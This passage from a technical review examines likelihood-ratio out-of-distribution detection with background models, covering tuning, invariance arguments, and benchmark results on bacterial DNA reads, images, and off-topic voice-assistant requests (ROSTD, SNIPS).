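| Ratio, background of 52%, 43% and 5% | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ratio, background of 80%, 10% and 10% | 0.41 | −0.46 | 0.87 |

The 80% background model works because it is much closer to the OOD text (a divergence of 0.10) than the foreground model is (0.56), even though it doesn't model either text accurately.

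The 52% background model is too similar to the foreground model. Real models contain training errors, and when two models are nearly the same, their separate errors can be larger than the difference between the models. The ratio then consists mostly of error. Without these errors, a small difference would do no harm, because multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking.

The likelihood ratio fails at both extremes of the substitution rate used to train the background model. At a rate of 0, the two models learn from the same data, and the ratio is close to zero for every input. At a rate of 1, the background data are pure noise, so the background model becomes uniform and the ratio ranks inputs of equal length the same way plain likelihood does. Both failures appeared in the DNA experiments of Ren and colleagues, where the weakest noise with no other adjustment gave an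 AUROC of 0.551 on validation data.

### How to train the two models

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the foreground model on the in-distribution data.
2. Copy the data. At each position, with probability μ, replace the symbol with one drawn at random from the vocabulary, each symbol being equally likely.
3. Train a background model with the same architecture on the altered copy. Optionally add L2 regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on the squares of the model's weights, which discourages it from memorising detail.
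4. Score each new input, unaltered, under both models and subtract.
5. Flag the input if the ratio is below a threshold.

In the paper's main text, the second step always substitutes a different symbol, but its pseudocode draws from the whole vocabulary, so the replacement is sometimes the original symbol. With four DNA letters, this happens a quarter of the time, so a nominal rate of 20% changes only 15% of the letters. The difference is negligible with 256 pixel values or thousands of words. The noise and the L2 penalty have related effects, and under some conditions they are equivalent, according to earlier results that Ren and colleagues cite. The paper doesn't specify a threshold, but an operator could set one using held-out in-distribution inputs, for instance at the value that 95% of them exceed.

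Ren and colleagues prefer to choose μ and λ using OOD examples of a different kind from those in the final test. For the clothing images, they tuned on pictures of letters, trying substitution rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and then tested on handwritten digits. When no OOD examples are available, they make some by altering in-distribution inputs, at a rate of 2% for images and 10% for DNA. The DNA rate has a biological basis, because bacteria of the same family share about 90% of their sequence. There is no comparable figure for how much an off-topic sentence differs from an on-topic one.

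Ren and colleagues conclude that the settings are easy to tune, but their own results on images leave room for doubt. Tuning on letters chose a rate of 30% and led to an AUROC of 0.996 on digits. Tuning on artificial examples chose 10%, which gave 0.958 on digits. In the tuning run the paper reports, that second setting got 0.414 on letters, worse than guessing, and the best of the nine settings reached only 0.798. So the same background model can work well for one kind of unfamiliar image and fail for another. (On DNA, both ways of tuning chose the same settings.)

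### Backgrounds made without noise

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, train the background model on a much broader dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images. A model of images in general should capture the low-level features that natural images share, such as smooth patches. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the main model's should then leave what is specific to the in-distribution data. The text version uses a pretrained language model as the background.

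When both models were Glow and the in-distribution data was CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.088 to 0.939, slightly above the 0.931 that Ren and colleagues got from altered images. Similar photographs were much harder to detect. When the OOD data was CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same style but different classes, the AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.668. With the two datasets swapped, it rose from 0.492 to 0.528. The KL criterion would predict this, because a model of images in general doesn't fit one dataset much better than the other.

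The experiments also support using the same architecture for both models. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired the Glow foreground with a PixelCNN background, the AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.166. PixelCNN fits the CIFAR-10 photographs far better than Glow does, but its advantage is smaller on house numbers, so the subtraction penalised the familiar images most. The opposite pairing, a PixelCNN foreground with a Glow background, did no harm and reached 0.948. A mismatch therefore seems harmful mainly when the background model is the stronger one.

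Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, need neither noise nor extra data. Their background model trains on the same images as the foreground model but predicts each pixel only from those nearby, in the standard version from up to three rows above and three pixels to the left. They assume that the full model is a product of a local and a non-local part:

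p_full(x) = p_local(x) × p_non-local(x) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the full model's probability by the local model's leaves the non-local part, up to that constant, which doesn't affect rankings. Nobody has to label pixels as background or semantic, a division the paper says may not suit every image.

They measured how much the wider view helps, in bits per pixel value, where lower is better:

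| Images | Full model | Local model | Local minus full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (in-distribution) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| Digits (OOD) | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (in-distribution) | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| House numbers (OOD) | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |

The last column is the average ratio per pixel value. Summed over the image, it comes to about 400 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and roughly zero for a house number. These measurements show the cancellation that Ren and colleagues assumed. The AUROC was 1.000 for digits and 0.969 for house numbers.

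The paper leaves text to later work, and short requests would be a problem. The obvious counterpart to the local image model is a language model that reads only the last few words. If it reads two, it has the whole context of a three-word request, so it should agree with the full model everywhere. "Set an alarm" and "is it on" would then both get a ratio of about zero. The paper notes the same limit for images, where the ratio becomes constant as the local window grows and the local model approaches the full one.

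### Must the background resemble real OOD data?

Lin and Gu object that the ratio Ren and colleagues use is not a principled test because it does not compare the in-distribution and OOD densities. Requests with random words swapped in are indeed nothing like what users send. But in the same passage, Lin and Gu partly withdraw the objection by adding that such methods can be seen as special cases of their own framework, with different stand-ins for OOD text. Their own method uses Wikipedia text as the stand-in, which is closer to off-topic sentences but still a guess.

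One of Ren and colleagues' comparisons strengthens Lin and Gu's objection. A perfect classifier that separates in-distribution inputs from altered ones would compute the same log-ratio, plus a constant. If the ratio worked because the Neyman–Pearson lemma applied to those two densities, such a classifier should work as well. In the test on clothing and digits, the classifier got an average AUROC of 0.455, while the ratio got 0.994. Ren and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each. They suggest that the classifier learns features that help it detect noise but don't carry over to real OOD inputs. The ratio's success must then depend on how two generative models behave on inputs that neither has seen, which the lemma doesn't address.

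The objection takes away the guarantee of optimality, but a detector can be useful without one. By the KL identity, the average ratios come out in the right order whenever

KL(P ‖ p_b) − KL(P ‖ p_f) > KL(Q ‖ p_b) − KL(Q ‖ p_f)

The foreground model's advantage over the background model has to be larger on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. A crude background model can meet this condition, as the 80% background did in the three-word language, or fail to, as the results on letters suggest. There is no way to check without OOD data. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, report that methods that use altered inputs as artificial outliers fail on certain OOD datasets. Any test has to assume something about OOD inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite a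 proof that no test does better than chance when the outlier distribution is completely unspecified.

### Does the score depend on how the data are encoded?

The main argument of Le Lan and Dinh is aimed at plain likelihood. They hold that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how one writes it down, provided the rewriting is reversible. Densities violate this. If z = g(x) is a reversible change of representation, then

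p(z) = p(x) / |J(x)|

J(x) measures how much g stretches space around x. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. If we record x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. The first value is now nine times as dense as the second, even though x² carries the same information as x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density, so even a perfect model of the data doesn't determine which inputs are anomalous.

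The ratio escapes this. The factor J(x) depends on the input and the change of representation, and both models' densities get the same one:

log [p_f(x) / |J(x)|] − log [p_b(x) / |J(x)|] = log p_f(x) − log p_b(x)

Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios partly for this reason, and partly because anyone who uses a ratio must openly state a guess about the anomalies. Their objection therefore supports using the ratio.

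The argument mostly does not apply to text, because a language model gives each sequence a probability, not a density. Renumbering the vocabulary doesn't change these probabilities, and there is no continuous space to stretch. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of units is still similarly arbitrary, such as how to split text into tokens or whether to reduce words to their stems. For example, a system that ignores capital letters merges "Alarm" with "alarm" and adds their probabilities, which raises the likelihood of any request containing the word.

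The ratio is less sensitive to this, but it can still change. If the foreground model gives the two forms probabilities of 0.03 and 0.17, and the background model gives each 0.01, their ratios are 3 and 17. After merging, the ratio is 0.20/0.02, or 10. A merged ratio always lies between the two original ratios, so merging forms with the same ratio leaves it unchanged, even though the merged form has a higher likelihood than either original.

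## Did the ratio help on bacterial DNA and on images?

Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on one DNA dataset and two pairs of image datasets, and it beat plain likelihood on all three. The gains were very large on images and moderate on DNA. The DNA result is more informative, because the unfamiliar bacteria resemble the familiar ones and the test is modeled on a problem that laboratories have.

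### A benchmark split by date

A doctor treating sepsis needs to know which bacteria are in the patient's blood. Sequencing the DNA in a blood sample yields short fragments called reads, and a classifier can assign each read to a genus, the level of classification above species. But the classifier can only choose among the genera in its training data. Biologists keep discovering new bacteria, and Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. A classifier that confidently assigns a read from one of these bacteria to *Salmonella* could lead to the wrong treatment.

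To build the benchmark, Ren and colleagues downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes from a public database in September 2018, labelled them by genus and cut them into reads of 250 bases, a common length for sequencing machines. They then split the data at the start of 2011 and of 2016.

| Part | Familiar reads | Unfamiliar reads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 genera discovered before 2011 | none |
| Validation | the same 10 genera, from genomes released in 2011–2015 | 60 genera discovered in 2011–2015 |
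| Test | the same 10 genera, from genomes released since 2016 | 60 other genera, discovered since 2016 |

The split by date imitates real use, in which a classifier is trained on the bacteria known on one day and then used on those discovered later. The familiar reads also come from newly sequenced genomes, so a detector has to accept new strains of *Salmonella* while flagging new genera. The validation genera let researchers tune a detector without seeing any of the genera in the final test. The copy of the dataset distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 100,000 training reads for each familiar genus, plus 10,000 reads per genus for validation and another 10,000 for the test.

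The benchmark is still simpler than a real sample. Ren and colleagues scored equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar reads, whereas most reads in a real sample may be unfamiliar. They also chose the genera with the most data and left out contamination from human or plant DNA, which a working system would also have to reject.

### How much the ratio gained on DNA

The foreground model was an LSTM that predicted the next base correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four bases. The background model was trained on altered reads, with or without the L2 penalty.

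Most of the competing scores came from a classifier that was about 82% accurate on validation reads. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained classifiers. ODIN slightly changes the input and rescales the softmax. A DNA letter can't be changed slightly, so Ren and colleagues applied the change just before the network's last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average.

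| Score | AUROC | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.626 | 0.661 |
| Ratio, substitutions only | 0.732 | 0.534 |
| Ratio, substitutions and L2 penalty | 0.755 | 0.474 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.634 | 0.669 |
| Adjusted ODIN | 0.697 | 0.550 |
| Ensemble of 5 classifiers | 0.682 | 0.589 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 | 0.747 |
| Binary classifier, real against altered reads | 0.635 | 0.619 |

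The ratio had the best result on both measures, without using any genus labels. It beat adjusted ODIN by 0.058, well beyond the standard errors of 0.005 and 0.010. It also depended much less on GC-content than plain likelihood did. As with clothing and digits, a binary classifier trained to recognise altered inputs did much worse than the ratio.

With an AUROC of 0.755, the ratio made about a third fewer ranking errors than plain likelihood, but it still ranked an unfamiliar read above a familiar one in roughly one pair out of four.

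Suppose that a sample yields 1,000 reads, 700 of them from unknown genera, and that FPR80 counts unfamiliar reads as positive. A threshold that catches 80% of the unfamiliar reads lets 140 through. It also flags 142 of the 300 familiar reads, leaving 158. Unknown genera then make up 47% of the reads the classifier labels, compared with 70% without a detector and 58% under plain likelihood. If FPR80 instead counts familiar reads as positive, the detector keeps 240 familiar reads and 332 unfamiliar ones, so 58% of the accepted reads are from unknown genera. That would be a real improvement, but nobody could base a diagnosis on single reads filtered this way.

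### How much tuning it needed

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), which proposed the complexity correction, objects that the ratio adds two settings to tune and works only if both models capture the background equally well. The first objection mattered little on DNA. Ren and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the two settings, substitution rate and L2 strength, and scored each on 2,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar validation reads. The table gives the AUROC.

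| L2 strength | 1% substituted | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.664 | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.694 | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.747 | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

Fifteen of the 20 settings have an AUROC between 0.747 and 0.775. The lowest, 0.551 in the top left corner, comes from two nearly identical models. In the bottom right corner, heavy noise and a strong penalty stop the background model from learning useful patterns, and the AUROC drops to 0.706.

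The first column suggests that the substitutions are not essential. With only 1% of letters replaced, adding a penalty of 10⁻⁴ raises the AUROC from 0.551 to 0.768, almost the best value in the table. The method seems to need a background model that is weaker than the foreground model by a suitable amount, and the penalty can produce that nearly by itself. Without a penalty, the best substitution rate was the highest one tried, so a higher rate might have done better.

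The chosen setting, 10% and 10⁻⁴, scored 0.775 on the validation genera and 0.755 on the test genera. A small drop like this is normal after choosing the best of 20 settings, and the two sets also contain different bacteria.

### Which bacteria the ratio missed

The ratio's AUROC varied widely across the 60 test genera. Ren and colleagues measured each genus's distance from the ten familiar genera by comparing how often short DNA "words" occur in its representative genome and in theirs. Distance to the nearest familiar genus correlated with the ratio's AUROC at 0.570, so more distant genera were usually easier to detect, but distance explains only about a third of the variance. The correlation was 0.277 for the ensemble of 20 classifiers.

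The ratio did better than the ensemble on 42 of the 60 genera. It failed on the two closest ones, *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia*, where the ensemble did well.

| Unfamiliar genus | Ratio, AUROC | Ensemble of 20, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *Leclercia* | 0.514 | 0.807 |
| *Lelliottia* | 0.535 | 0.866 |
| *Plesiomonas* | 0.646 | 0.814 |
| *Tatumella* | 0.660 | 0.828 |
| *Actinoalloteichus* | 0.706 | 0.425 |
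| *Aeromicrobium* | 0.658 | 0.392 |
| *Dietzia* | 0.796 | 0.306 |

The first four genera in the table may be hard to detect because they belong to the same order as *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*, which are all in the training data. A foreground model that has learned the patterns of this order will also predict a close relative such as *Leclercia* well. It then has the same advantage over the background model on *Leclercia* as on the genera it was trained on, so the ratio can't separate them.

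The classifiers, by contrast, have to tell *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Yersinia* apart. When a read comes from a relative of all three, their predictions probably differ, which lowers the ensemble's confidence and marks the read as unfamiliar. The last three genera in the table belong to the same phylum, a much broader grouping, as *Mycobacterium*, which is the only genus from that phylum in the training data. The classifiers may therefore all predict *Mycobacterium* with high confidence. In about 69% of pairs, the ensemble was more confident on the *Dietzia* read than on the familiar one.

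This explanation comes from the pattern in the scores, and Ren and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, the two methods make different mistakes, and combining them could work better than using either alone. The ratio would also be weakest on close relatives of known bacteria, which may be the cases a laboratory most wants to catch when the genus causes disease.

### Images as a check on generality

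The correction helped on images as well as on DNA. Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for both models. The table gives the AUROC averaged over ten training runs.

| Score | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Ratio, substitutions only | 0.973 | 0.931 |
| Ratio, substitutions and L2 penalty | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.734 | 0.910 |
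| ODIN | 0.752 | 0.938 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 |

In both cases the ratio reverses an almost completely wrong ranking. On clothing against digits, it is also the best method tested, with an FPR80 of 0.001 compared with 1.000 for plain likelihood. In a pixel-by-pixel map, most of the ratio's value comes from the object, not the black background. The ratios for digits cluster around zero, while those for clothing are mostly positive.

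Shirts and bags of a typical shape got the highest ratios. Striped dresses and sandals with high straps got the lowest, so a detector would wrongly flag these unusual items before it flagged ordinary ones. The result also depended on the details of training. When Ren and colleagues rescaled the pixel values before feeding them to the models, the AUROC was 0.936 instead of 0.994. (They also trained this version for longer, so the rescaling may not account for the whole difference.)

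On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the ratio corrected the likelihood's failure, but the ensemble did better, at 0.946. Even the maximum softmax probability scored 0.910, and the ratio's standard error of 0.032 is too large to show that the ratio is better. The classifier methods have the advantage of class labels, which the ratio doesn't use, but someone who already has a trained classifier needs no more labels to use these methods.

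No competing method was reliable across all three tests. The Mahalanobis distance came second on clothing, did poorly on house numbers and was close to guessing on DNA. Ren and colleagues suggest that it works when unfamiliar inputs differ greatly from familiar ones, as digits do from clothing, and fails when the two are closely related, as the bacteria are. But that would not explain its poor result on house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles that were the familiar images in that test.

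The ratio's own results fit the distinction between near and far OOD better. Digits and house numbers are far OOD, while new genera are near OOD, so the 0.994 on digits is a poor guide to how the ratio will do on unseen classes of the same kind of data. Schirrmeister and colleagues' result of 0.668 on similar photographs, with a broader background model, also suggests this.

### What followed on the DNA benchmark

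These results are from 2019, and the models are small by current standards. The first large improvement came from pretraining. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) trained BERT, a transformer, to fill in the 15% of letters they had hidden in unlabelled reads, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten familiar genera. It reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for an ordinary convolutional network. The AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.735 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.648 to 0.775 for the Mahalanobis distance.

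Fort and colleagues report improving on the previous best result, from 0.66 to 0.77. They leave out the ratio's 0.755, so the actual improvement was about 0.02. They also pretrained on the unlabelled validation data, which the 2019 models did not have.

The 0.775 also depends on when fine-tuning stops. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tracked the Mahalanobis score during training. With BERT, it peaked at 0.775 early in fine-tuning, when the classifier's test accuracy was only 84.0%, and ended at 0.559. Fort and colleagues had used validation data, including unfamiliar genera, to choose when to stop training for each score, so their best detector was probably an undertrained classifier. Getting both its detection performance and the 89.8% accuracy would then require running two versions of the network.

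The same instability affects the older comparison. With the convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.662 after 50,000 training steps and fell to 0.531 after 500,000, while the classifier kept improving. The 0.525 in the 2019 results may therefore depend as much on when training stopped as on the method.

Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance as a remedy. It subtracts a background distance fitted to all classes together, much as the likelihood ratio subtracts a background likelihood. The new score stayed stable as the classifier's accuracy levelled off. The table compares scores at the end of training, without tuning on unfamiliar genera.

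| Classifier | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| BERT, pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

The subtraction does much better than the plain distance. With the stronger classifier, however, it does no better than the maximum softmax probability, and all of these scores fall below the two LSTMs' 0.755. The comparison slightly favours the LSTMs, because Ren and colleagues tuned their background model on the validation genera.

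Training on examples of the unfamiliar genera helps more than any of these changes. Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on BERT's features, using ten labelled reads from each of the 60 test genera, and the AUROC rose to about 0.86. With up to 100 reads per genus, the best result was 0.885. But a laboratory that has reads from a new genus has already found it, so these figures apply only to recognising known outliers.

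*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) continued work on the classifier itself by changing the network so that its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data. On this benchmark, an ensemble of the modified networks detected new genera better than an ordinary ensemble.

No test of a DNA foundation model (a large model pretrained on many genomes) on this benchmark appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning in Genomic Language Models* (Hearne and Rosen, 2025) comes closest, but it used different data. Hearne and Rosen trained small classifiers to sort bacterial reads using features from the Nucleotide Transformer, a 100-million-parameter model pretrained on the DNA of many species. One classifier estimated its uncertainty by switching off random units and comparing the predictions.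 The other used an Epinet, a small additional network that models the uncertainty directly.

| Unfamiliar reads | Random switching, AUROC | Epinet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria held out of training | 0.527 | 0.643 |
| Archaea | 0.436 | 0.744 |
| Viruses | 0.447 | 0.775 |

These figures are not comparable with 0.755, because the genomes and the task differ, but they suggest that large-scale pretraining doesn't make new bacteria easy to detect. Even with the better method, held-out bacteria were harder to detect than archaea or viruses, which are far less like the training data. Both methods rely on a classifier's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a likelihood ratio between two DNA foundation models would work. A later preprint by Hearne, Refahi and colleagues, *Improving genomic language model reliability under distribution shift*, extends the comparison to several models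 and again finds that epistemic networks, which include Epinet, can make classification more reliable.

Newer test data may also use longer reads. *PBsim Taxanomic Classification ID/OOD benchmark dataset* (2026) contains reads of about 6,000 bases, simulated from 4,634 genomes, one per genus. These reads are 24 times as long as those in the 2019 benchmark. A longer read gives a detector more evidence, since a log-likelihood ratio adds up small differences over every base. But the older length is still realistic, as *Fast and accurate taxonomic domain assignment of short metagenomic reads using BBERT* reports that almost all existing data from mixed samples consist of reads of at most 300 bases.

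## Did the ratio help on text with small language models?

The ratio usually helped on short requests to voice assistants, but the size of the gain depended on how the background model was trained, and scores from an ordinary classifier sometimes worked as well. Gangal and colleagues ran the main experiment, which they believe was the first to use the ratio on natural language. They had to work out how to apply random replacement to text, because their requests contain more than 11,000 different words, whereas DNA has four letters.

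### Two sets of requests

Gangal and colleagues collected off-topic requests in a dataset called ROSTD (Real Out-of-Domain Sentences From Task-oriented Dialog). Annotators wrote the requests after seeing examples of every intent the assistant handles. The sentences had to be sensible, grammatical English, so that a detector could not succeed by spotting gibberish. Two other people judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. This left 4,590 requests. About a third are vague queries, 28% ask for an opinion ("What color goes well with navy blue?"), and 21% ask for an action the assistant can't perform, such as sending money.

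The other dataset, SNIPS, has about 14,500 requests with seven intents and no off-topic examples. Gangal and colleagues therefore kept enough intents to cover at least 75% of the training requests and treated requests with the other intents as OOD. They averaged the results over five random choices of intents. The OOD requests come from the same collection as the in-distribution ones, so they differ mostly in meaning. In ROSTD, different people wrote the in-distribution and OOD requests, so the two may also differ in style.

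### Three ways to replace words

The language models were LSTMs, as in the DNA experiments. Gangal and colleagues trained the background model on requests in which they had replaced each word with probability 50%, which worked better than 10%, 30% or 70%. At 50%, about one in 128 seven-word requests has no words replaced.

They drew the replacement words uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to each word's frequency, or in proportion to the square root of its frequency. The choice affects what cancels in the ratio. The table shows the altered text at a 50% replacement rate for an imaginary language in which one common word makes up 64% of the text and nine rarer words make up 4% each. The last two columns give each word's log ratio when both models predict from word frequencies alone.

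| Replacements drawn | Common word, share of altered text | Each rarer word, share | Log ratio, common word | Log ratio, rarer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 37% | 7.0% | 0.55 | −0.56 |
| By square root of frequency | 47% | 5.8% | 0.30 | −0.38 |
| By frequency | 64% | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |

With uniform replacement, the ratio is higher for common words and lower for rare ones, wherever they occur. Frequency-based replacement removes this effect, so the ratio depends only on how well each word fits its context. But "alarm" is then as common in the altered text as in the original, and the background model learns the assistant's vocabulary along with the filler words. The square-root scheme is a compromise between uniform and frequency-based replacement.

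### A foreground model that uses the labels

Plain likelihood ignores the intent labels, which the assistant's developers already have. Gangal and colleagues use them by training a generative classifier, which models the request given each label. One LSTM serves all the labels. At every word, the network appends a list of 20 numbers representing the label to the LSTM's internal state before predicting the next word. Adding up the results over all labels gives the marginal likelihood:

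p(x) = Σ p(x | y) × p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of training requests with label y. This p(x) can replace the ordinary foreground likelihood, with or without a background model. The background model does not use the labels.

To see why labels might help, suppose half of all requests are about alarms and half are about the weather, and someone types "cancel weather". Given the alarm label, "cancel" has a probability of 0.2 and "weather" after it has a probability of 0.001, so the phrase has a probability of 0.0002. Given the weather label, the two word probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.3, so the phrase has a probability of 0.00015. The marginal likelihood is the average of the two, 0.000175. A model that uses only each word's overall frequency would give about 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.015, over 80 times higher.

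A perfect unlabelled model would also give 0.000175, since both models estimate the same p(x). The labels therefore don't change the foreground model's target distribution, but they can help a small network learn it from 30,000 requests.

### What the experiment found

FPR95 here treats OOD as the positive class, so it measures false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Foreground | Replacements for background | ROSTD, AUROC | ROSTD, FPR95 | SNIPS, AUROC | SNIPS, FPR95 |
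|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled LSTM | no background model | 0.954 | 18.9% | 0.817 | 54.6% |
| Unlabelled LSTM | uniform | 0.947 | 36.7% | 0.900 | 44.6% |
| Unlabelled LSTM | by frequency | 0.936 | 42.2% | 0.940 | 27.0% |
| Unlabelled LSTM | by square root | 0.964 | 20.1% | 0.927 | 35.2% |
| Generative classifier | no background model | 0.974 | 10.9% | 0.852 | 44.6% |
| Generative classifier | uniform | 0.977 | 13.7% | 0.924 | 29.3% |
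| Generative classifier | by frequency | 0.979 | 10.6% | 0.958 | 18.5% |
| Generative classifier | by square root | 0.982 | 7.4% | 0.942 | 22.2% |

On SNIPS, using a background model with frequency-based replacement raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.940, while adding labels alone raised it only to 0.852. On ROSTD, plain likelihood already worked well, and labels helped more than the background model did. The best combination on each dataset used both labels and a background model.

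The best replacement scheme also differed between the datasets. Drawing words by frequency worked best on SNIPS but, with the unlabelled LSTM, worst on ROSTD. One possible reason is that SNIPS has about as many different words as ROSTD but less than half as many training requests, so its ordinary requests may contain more rare words. A ratio that penalises rare words would then wrongly flag many of those requests. In ROSTD, rare words may be a better sign that a request is off-topic. Gangal and colleagues did not test this explanation. A developer without OOD examples could not tell which scheme would work best, so the safest choice is the square-root scheme, which raised the AUROC in every comparison in the paper.

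### Does the ratio always beat plain likelihood?

The ratio did not always outperform the corresponding plain likelihood in Gangal and colleagues' results, although they write that it does. On ROSTD, the ratio with uniform replacement lowered the unlabelled model's AUROC from 0.954 to 0.947 and nearly doubled its FPR95. False alarms on the test set's 8,621 ordinary requests would rise from about 1,630 to about 3,160.

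The paper makes 18 such comparisons, including those on a version of ROSTD that merges the 12 intents into three. Adding a background model lowered AUROC in three comparisons and worsened FPR95 in six. All three replacement schemes worsened FPR95 for the unlabelled model on ROSTD.

The claim does hold for the paper's other two measures, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve. F1 combines the share of OOD requests caught with the share of flagged requests that are really OOD. The area under the precision–recall curve depends heavily on whether the most suspicious requests are OOD. With uniform replacement on ROSTD, this area rose from 0.874 to 0.911 even as the AUROC fell.

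These results are consistent with each other if the ratio identifies the most obvious off-topic requests better but gives some less obvious ones a high score. FPR95 is sensitive to those high-scoring requests because catching 95% of the OOD requests means raising the threshold until it includes most of them. The ratio with uniform replacement could therefore suit an assistant that flags only the clearest cases, but would be a poor choice for one that has to catch nearly all off-topic requests.

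### Scores from the classifier alone

Gangal and colleagues also tested scores that need no language model. On ROSTD, the maximum softmax probability of an LSTM classifier had an AUROC of only 0.708. Measuring how far the predicted label probabilities were from uniform gave 0.769. Replacing the uniform distribution with the label frequencies in the training data raised this to 0.958, slightly above plain likelihood. The score is

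KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(y | x) × log [p(y | x) / r(y)]

where r(y) is the share of training requests with label y. A low value points to OOD.

This works because a classifier with no useful evidence may predict the label frequencies. Suppose the three labels make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training data. An off-topic request that gets these probabilities has a maximum softmax probability of 0.80. An ordinary request with the rarest label might get 25%, 5% and 70%, for a maximum of 0.70, so the maximum softmax probability ranks the off-topic request as more familiar. The adjusted score reverses the order, giving 0 for the off-topic request and 1.50 for the ordinary one.

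The best ratio with an unlabelled foreground reached 0.964 on ROSTD. This was only 0.006 above the adjusted score, which had a standard deviation of 0.013. The generative classifier with a background model was clearly better, at 0.982.

On SNIPS, where the labels are nearly balanced, the adjustment makes little difference. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.935, or 0.943 after rescaling the softmax to make it less confident. The ratio scored 0.940 with an unlabelled foreground and 0.958 with the generative classifier. The standard deviations were 0.045 for both softmax scores and 0.027 for the best ratio, so five random splits are too few to establish that the ratio is better. The unscaled softmax score had the lowest average FPR95, at 16.7%, though this varied greatly between splits.

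The low softmax result on ROSTD may be due more to the LSTM classifier than to softmax scores in general. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested the ratio again, using two LSTMs and 50% uniform replacement. They compared it with softmax scores from several classifiers, including RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of text. They used both ROSTD and CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents and its own off-topic requests. The table gives the AUROC.

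| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, two LSTMs | 0.977 | 0.835 | 0.914 |
| Maximum softmax, LSTM classifier | 0.737 | 0.817 | 0.909 |
| Maximum softmax, bag-of-words classifier | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.915 |
| Maximum softmax, convolutional classifier | 0.952 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| Maximum softmax, RoBERTa classifier | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.971 |

The bag-of-words classifier ignores word order, yet it beat the ratio by 0.089 on SNIPS and matched it on CLINC150. It also did slightly better on the version of ROSTD with three merged intents, at 0.980 against 0.977. The ratio therefore beat the small classifiers only on the original ROSTD labels, and even there RoBERTa did better. Pretraining helps a classifier even when labels are scarce. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained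 RoBERTa on five requests per intent, and its maximum softmax probability scored 0.921 as a detector on ROSTD.

The rerun also shows that the ratio's results are unstable. With uniform replacement, Gangal and colleagues got 0.947 on ROSTD and 0.900 on SNIPS, whereas Podolskiy and colleagues got 0.977 and 0.835. Different random splits may explain part of the gap on SNIPS. Podolskiy and colleagues also report that training the background model gives variable results because the vocabulary is so large, and that the model can still learn meaning from the altered requests. At a replacement rate of 50%, for example, half the occurrences of "alarm" remain for it to learn from.

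### Which kinds of unfamiliar text does likelihood catch?

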